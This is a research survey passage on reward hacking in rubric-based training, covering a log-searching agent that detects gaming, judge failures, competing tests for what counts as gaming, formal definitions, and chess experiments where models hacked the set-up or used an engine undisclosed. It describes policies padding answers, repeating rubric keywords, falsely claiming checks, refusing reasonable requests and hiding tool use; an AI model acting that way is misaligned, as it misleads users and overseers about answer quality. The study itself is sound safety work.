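Training logs contain thousands of responses with their rewards, and a language model can search them for signs of gaming. Wang and colleagues built an agent to do this and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which the policy had learned to exploit a planted preference. The agent can read each response, its prompt, rubric, training step and total reward, but not how much of the reward came from the planted preference, since that would reveal the answer.

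The agent first compares early and late responses. If it notices a possible shortcut, such as a recurring closing phrase, it runs code to count how often the phrase appears and narrow down when it began to spread. It also reads high-reward responses to check its hypothesis. Finally, it either reports a step with supporting evidence or stops without raising an alarm.

Wang and colleagues compared the agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that examined each step separately. The second column of the table gives the total distance between each method's estimates and the reference steps. The third includes only the distance outside the range of plausible steps.

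| Method | Total error (steps) | Error outside the range | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| New agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 217 (three runs) | 172 (three runs) | 3 |

In five of the six runs, the best version of the agent placed the start of gaming within 16 steps of the reference. It was off by 82 steps in the run with the rigid three-part format, where gaming began so gradually that the plausible range for its start covers 142 steps. Claude Code found gaming in every run but sometimes placed it far too early, as when it used Opus and chose step 121 instead of step 301 for the format run. The step-by-step monitor missed the gaming in all three medical runs, even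 when shown the rewards. A closing such as "feel free to ask" becomes suspicious only when it spreads across many responses.

The agent needs late responses for comparison, so it is better at finding a version to return to than at giving an early warning. Every run in the table contained gaming, so these figures don't measure the agent's false-alarm rate. The planted patterns were also easy to count. A policy that gradually drops qualifications or replaces specific claims with general ones may leave no phrase for the agent to search for.

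### When several checks miss the same fault

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues found refusals in one policy's answers that had misled two judges, including one not used in training. Models also share preferences, and *AI-Slop to AI-Polish* (2025) reports that they prefer their own writing to the work of Nobel Prize winners. If every judge on a panel favors polished, comprehensive prose, a unanimous verdict may only reflect that preference. Disagreement at least signals a problem, as when the two judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reached nearly opposite conclusions about the science policy.

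Good criteria don't make up for a weak judge. Li and colleagues had four judges apply their revised rubrics to human and AI writing. All four favoured the human text for paper sections, but the weakest, Qwen3.5-27B, favoured the AI text for stories and Wikipedia articles.

Held-out criteria can have the same gaps as the training rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't use HealthBench's criteria in training, but 76.1% of the weight in those criteria is still for containing something. The strong-judge policy's HealthBench score rose, yet the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when it judged without a rubric. A developer could have mistaken the rising score for independent confirmation. Held-out criteria are most useful if they test something different from the training rubric, such as whether the main advice is easy to find.

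A stronger judge may not exist for the most capable models. Goel and colleagues could use Claude to check a policy with 30 billion parameters, but they point out that a company training a leading model would need human experts for these checks as well.

Experts make grading mistakes too. In the co-scientist study, they tended to mark a rubric item as satisfied if the plan addressed it at all, even imperfectly. The same leniency leads model judges to give false credit. Experts who don't check each claim can also miss an error in a confident, well-organized answer, and the risk grows with the length of the answer and the number of pairs they still have to read.

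Farrow and colleagues used planted errors to test medical rubrics, and the same technique could measure how carefully the experts read. If 20 of 200 pairs each consisted of an answer and a copy with one serious error, the measure would be the share of these copies that the experts rejected. The win rate would have to exclude these pairs, leaving 180 for the comparison.

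## Where satisfying a rubric ends and gaming it begins

Held-out criteria, other judges and experts can show that part of a policy's gain is spurious, but someone still has to decide which of its habits count as gaming. There are at least four plausible tests, and they disagree about quite ordinary cases. These five are useful for comparing them:

- The *disclaimer*. Someone asks about stopping a blood-pressure drug. The response ends by advising them to talk to their doctor first, which a physician would also recommend and the rubric rewards.
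- The *buried warning*. A user describes an emergency. The response meets every criterion in the rubric, but it tells the user to call 911 only on the second page.
- The *named diagnosis*. A criterion requires the response to mention a blood clot in the lung as a possible cause of chest pain. The response includes it in a list of eight causes and never returns to it.
- The *word-count note*. A user asks for at most 100 words. The response has 96 and ends by stating, correctly, that it kept to the limit.
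- The *studious writer*. A student reads the marking criteria for an essay, sees that one of them rewards answering the strongest objection, and adds a good answer to it. The essay improves.

### The literal test

Under the literal test, a response complies if a careful reader would agree that it meets the criterion as written. Gaming means getting the credit without meeting the criterion. The premise is that a rubric works like the rules of a contest, where competitors have to follow only the published rules.

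The best argument for this test is that people can apply it without knowing who wrote the rubric or why. Two readers can compare a response with a criterion and discuss any disagreement. The test also catches the most obvious abuses, such as a response that claims to contain a derivation but doesn't.

One objection is that careful readers often disagree about broad criteria. Shan and Shao cite work in which rubric scores for qualities such as helpfulness agreed only moderately with the human consensus (a rank correlation of 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement), even though the rubric described each level of performance.

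A more serious objection is that a response can meet every criterion and still fail the user. The literal test does not rule out the buried warning, and layout barely affects a weighted sum of criteria. In one experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers added extra material to 35 medical answers. The reward rose by 41.4 points out of 100 when the material was placed at the end and by 40.3 when it was worked into the text.

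### The purpose test

The writer of a criterion usually wants the response to give the user something specific. Under the purpose test, a response complies only if it does so. The blood clot criterion presumably exists so that the patient learns why a clot is possible and what to do about it, and a response that only lists a clot among eight causes explains neither.

This test is closest to what people usually mean by gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as often pursuing a stated objective exactly, which exposes a mismatch with what the designers intended. Rubric writers can also use the test as a goal, since a well-written criterion is hard to meet without serving its purpose. When researchers added the name of a relevant item without any analysis, only 37 of 300 medical answers kept the same reward, compared with 195 of 300 in science, where many criteria ask for derivations.

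Rubrics seldom include the purpose of each criterion, so anyone who dislikes an answer can think of a purpose that it fails to serve. Language models also write many of the rubrics used in training, so there may be no human author who can explain them. The rubric for nursemaid's elbow rewards the exact phrase "ligament laxity", perhaps to make sure the answer explains the cause of the injury, or perhaps only because the phrase appeared in a reference answer. Developers could reduce this problem by recording each criterion's purpose before training starts.

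### The whole-answer test

Criteria are only a means to a good answer, so one could set them aside and have an informed expert compare the model's answer with the one it would have written without the rubric reward. If the expert prefers the new answer, the model has satisfied the rubric as intended, but if the expert prefers the old one, the extra reward came from gaming.

The answer with the buried warning is the best case for this test. Most of its paragraphs serve a reasonable purpose, but putting them all before the one sentence the user needs causes harm. A reader who checks one criterion at a time may miss this problem, which an expert will notice when reading the whole answer.

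An expert's overall preference between two answers doesn't reliably show whether the model gamed the rubric. If training leads the model to add a correct dose and a false claim to have checked the guidelines, an expert may rightly prefer the new answer despite the false claim. An answer can also get worse through an ordinary mistake that earned no reward.

Overall preferences also depend on the grading method. Judges' verdicts on the long science answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* differed sharply, and the results from one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even seemed inconsistent with each other. It preferred the trained policy's answer in 262 of 300 pairs, but when it marked answers to the same questions on four general criteria, one at a time, the trained policy scored 12 to 13 points lower than the untrained model. Completeness can make up for repetition in a single overall verdict, much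 as easy criteria make up for important ones in a weighted sum, but not when the judge marks repetition separately.

### The motive test

Under the motive test, a response counts as gaming the rubric if the model wrote it that way because of the grader. One disclaimer could then count as gaming while an identical one does not, if the first was written to earn points and the second to protect the patient.

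The strongest reason to care about a model's motive is that it helps predict what the model will do next. A model that warns patients only because its grader rewards warnings may stop when the grader changes. This change in behavior can be large: Højmark and colleagues found that whether a late version of o3 kept or broke a promise depended largely on what it had learned about its grader.

The word "because" is ambiguous. If it means only that the reward caused the behaviour, then everything a policy learns from reinforcement learning is gaming, including giving the right dose. If it means that the model had the grader in mind, many clear cases of gaming may not count. The CHERRL policy that learned to end its medical answers with "feel free to ask" never read a description of its judge, and it could have learned the habit without any idea that a judge existed. The second meaning would also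 count the studious writer, who was thinking about the grader the whole time.

### The five cases compared

The table gives the verdict that seems most reasonable under each test.

| Case | Literal | Purpose | Whole answer | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Complies | Complies | Complies | Can't tell from the text |
| Buried warning | Complies | Fails for the urgent advice | Gaming | Can't tell from the text |
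| Named diagnosis | Complies | Gaming | Probably complies | Can't tell from the text |
| Word-count note | Complies | Complies | Hardly matters | Can't tell from the text |
| Studious writer | Complies | Complies | Complies | Gaming |

Neither test alone can separate satisfying a rubric from gaming it. The literal test is too permissive, since all five cases pass it. The motive test gives a definite result only for the student, who counts as gaming under it even though hardly anyone would make that accusation.

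The purpose test and the whole-answer test give different results for an answer that names the clot without explaining it. An expert might slightly prefer this answer to one that leaves the clot out, because the patient can at least ask a doctor about it. But the policy still earned points meant for an explanation it didn't give. If training keeps rewarding bare mentions, it does little to teach the policy to explain them.

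One response may be too little evidence to tell whether a policy is gaming the rubric. The disclaimer is good advice for someone who wants to stop taking a blood-pressure drug. But if the policy also gives it to someone who asks what a normal blood pressure is, it has learned to add the sentence whether or not it is needed. Shan and Shao treat such stock disclaimers as a form of exploitation.

The figures from Mahmoud and colleagues don't show whether their policy learned to add disclaimers where they weren't needed. After training, it met far more of the criteria that required a disclaimer, but those criteria only cover questions whose rubrics call for one. A better measure would be how often the policy adds a disclaimer when answering questions that physicians think don't need one.

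### Linguistic reward hacking

Shan and Shao use the term *linguistic reward hacking* for a policy that exploits gaps in the meaning of written criteria. The policy's responses satisfy a rubric's literal wording but violate its intended meaning, so they pass the literal test and fail the purpose test.

They trace the problem to two properties of ordinary language. Criteria are ambiguous, because what counts as "helpful" depends on the user's circumstances. They are also underspecified, because they usually state what to evaluate without stating how. Shan and Shao then distinguish three types:

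- *Verbosity exploitation*: the policy writes long answers with little substance to satisfy criteria about completeness.
- *Criterion bleeding*: the policy satisfies one criterion at the expense of another, for example by refusing reasonable requests in order to be safe.
- *Surface pattern matching*: the policy repeats the rubric's keywords, for example by writing "I have ensured safety".

The definition is clearer than the list, which combines false credits, empty compliance and bad trade-offs, problems that need different remedies. Writing "I have ensured safety" doesn't make a response safe, so it fails to meet a safety criterion even literally. Shan and Shao illustrate this type with judge errors that Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued, but those responses hadn't met the criterion as written either. An unnecessary refusal may fully serve the purpose of the safety criterion, and the harm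 is what the user gave up for it.

Under this concept, a response can meet a criterion's wording and still be gaming, but the concept doesn't specify whose account of the intended meaning should count. Shan and Shao present the concept as their own synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding.

One suggested check is whether a response scores consistently under different rubrics. For example, a developer could replace the criterion "mentions a blood clot in the lung" with "explains why a blood clot in the lung is possible". An answer that serves the criterion's purpose should keep its credit, while one that only mentions the clot should lose it.

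They also see an advantage in loose wording, which leaves room to make criteria more specific as training shows what the policy does. They call this a hypothesis that still needs testing.

### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the term. It compares two reward functions, such as a rubric reward and the true quality of the answers. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns under the proxy, and $J_2(\pi)$ the average it earns under the true reward. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

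$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is *hackable* if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, and *unhackable* if no such pair of policies exists.

Their main example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot earns a point only for cleaning the attic, it scores higher by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, even though it still ignores the kitchen.

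Skalse and colleagues conclude that leaving details out of a reward function is safe roughly when the omitted details together matter less than any single detail it includes. By analogy, a rubric with 30 criteria would be safe only if everything it omits, such as brevity, relevance and the accuracy of extra claims, together mattered less than its least important criterion.

If policies can choose their actions with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy has to rank all policies the same way as the true reward, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This problem remains even if we consider only policies that nearly maximize the proxy. If there is a finite list of distinct policies to choose from, however, there are always unhackable proxies that aren't equivalent to the true reward.

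Almost any realistic rubric could be gamed under this definition, but that doesn't show that a particular policy has gamed it. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked, and they call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy and true quality disagree only on excellent answers with low rubric scores, which training is unlikely to find.

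*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes that reward hacking occurs when optimizing a proxy makes the true reward lower than that of a base policy, such as the untrained model. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward for the base policy's behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, traffic engineers use average speed as a proxy for short journeys, which is reasonable because the two go together in normal driving. A policy trained on a rubric unrelated to quality would not be hacking under this definition, because the rubric was bad from the start.

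*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) instead treats it as a sign of gaming when the proxy rises from one step to the next while independently measured performance falls. The paper doesn't offer this as a complete definition, because an exploit can also raise the proxy without changing quality.

These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same training run. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained their medical policy with their weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose at first and later lost part of that gain, while the training judge's score kept rising. If we treat the HealthBench score as true quality, the reward is hackable and the late decline is a sign of overoptimization. But under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, no reward hacking occurred, because the final policy was still better than the untrained model.

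The choice of true reward matters just as much. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that training raised a policy's coverage and more than halved its appropriateness. This counts as improvement if the true reward is coverage, but as hacking if the true reward is appropriateness and the rubric began as a reasonable proxy for it. The mathematics doesn't specify the true reward, so before applying it, people have to choose whether to base that reward on purposes, expert preferences or some other standard.

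### Whether the rubric's author is to blame

On one view, literal compliance with a rubric is never the policy's fault. If a criterion requires a mention and the policy supplies one, the developers got what they asked for, and calling this gaming shifts the blame away from whoever wrote the rubric. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) partly supports this view, arguing that a collection of labelled reward hacks is also a collection of specification failures. It suggests examining which gap in each task's specification made the hack the best strategy.

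That advice helps anyone repairing a rubric find the missing penalty or imprecise verb, which blaming the policy would not do. It applies less well to false credits, because the criterion may be clear even when a judge accepts a derivation that isn't there.

The damage is the same whoever is at fault. A user who stops reading before the instruction to call 911 is in the same danger whether or not the rubric's author remembered to say where it should go. Rubric authors also can't list every way an answer could go wrong, so a standard that excuses whatever they failed to forbid would excuse most of the harm described in the experiments on padding.

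The two positions are compatible. "Gaming" describes how the policy raised its reward, so a policy can game a rubric even when the rubric's author is entirely to blame. Assigning blame helps to determine who should change what.

The dispute is sharper when a model is given written instructions that it could have understood. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a chess engine. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the set-up without further encouragement. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play wouldn't work.

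People disagree about whether this was cheating, which depends on what the instruction to win allowed. The difference between the models suggests that the instruction alone didn't determine the behaviour. The older models may have interpreted the instruction differently, or they may not have found the trick.

### When a clearer instruction changes the behaviour

Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested how much the prompt's wording matters by repeating an earlier experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays one game against a strong chess program. The prompt said the game would evaluate "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never disclosed the engine in its final output.

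Hoang suspected that a model trained to use tools might count them as part of its ability. He therefore changed the wording, without forbidding engines or any other tool:

| Wording | Games with engine use |
|---|---|
| "your ability" | 20 of 20 |
| "your own ability", with a linked paragraph defining it as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning | 0 of 5 |
| "your own ability", with a linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |
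| "your own ability", with a linked definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| "your own reasoning", with no definition | 1 of 10 |

The model lost all five games with the full definition and nine of the ten with "own reasoning" in the prompt. It mostly followed the clearer instruction, even though that meant giving up the only outcome that scored. Hoang found the short wordings by trying 41 versions of the prompt, but the figures for those wordings come from new games, so they aren't just the result of lucky trials in the search.

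Hoang concludes that researchers should distinguish failing to infer an unstated rule from knowingly breaking one. The results make a misunderstanding more plausible but don't prove it, because a model that understood the original request but follows only explicit rules would have behaved the same way.

In a comment on the post, Brendan Long objects that Hoang could try many wordings and see which one worked, but someone who relies on an AI system needs to know beforehand that it will do what they meant. This practical problem remains even if the model wasn't gaming the task at all.

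Clearer wording has a less direct effect in rubric training than it did for Hoang's model, which could read the new instruction and act on it at once. A policy that never sees the rubric can't misread a criterion, and a better criterion helps only if the judge enforces it and the rewards change as a result.

### The classification that fits best

No single test handles all five cases, but three tests work well in sequence. The first is whether the response meets the criterion as written, the second whether it serves the criterion's purpose, and the third whether the answer as a whole has become worse. This sequence extends Mahmoud and colleagues' distinction between judge errors and incomplete rubrics by dividing the incomplete-rubric cases in two.

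| Class | Criterion as written | Purpose | Whole answer | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False credit | Not met | – | – | The judge |
| Hollow compliance | Met | Not served | Better or worse | The wording of the criterion |
| Excessive compliance | Met | Served | Worse | The missing penalties or the way the points combine |
| Genuine compliance | Met | Served | No worse | Nothing |

The named diagnosis is hollow compliance. The buried warning is also partly hollow, since advice that comes too late doesn't serve its purpose. But it is better described as excessive compliance, because cutting the material around it would fix the answer without changing the advice. The studious writer and the disclaimer for the person with the blood-pressure drug are both examples of genuine compliance.

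Hollow and excessive compliance become gaming when a policy uses them to raise its reward, and false credits become gaming when the policy learns to produce them. An occasional false credit that training doesn't reinforce is only a judge's mistake. Motive isn't in the table because it doesn't change what the user receives. It is still worth studying separately, since it may affect how a model behaves under a different grader.

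Four kinds of case remain disputed:

- Routine disclaimers are reasonable in many individual answers, but they look like gaming if a policy adds them whether or not anyone needs them. Physicians may also disagree about when they are necessary.
- Some exploits leave the answer no worse, such as using a technical term twice because a criterion requires it. They fail the purpose test if the repetition serves no purpose, but they don't count as reward hacking under the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues.
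- Long science answers divide informed judges, so the whole-answer test gives no stable verdict.
- The word-count note is true and nearly harmless. But if the judge gives credit because of the note and doesn't count the words, training rewards the statement and not the restraint, and the policy may later make the same claim about an answer of 130 words.
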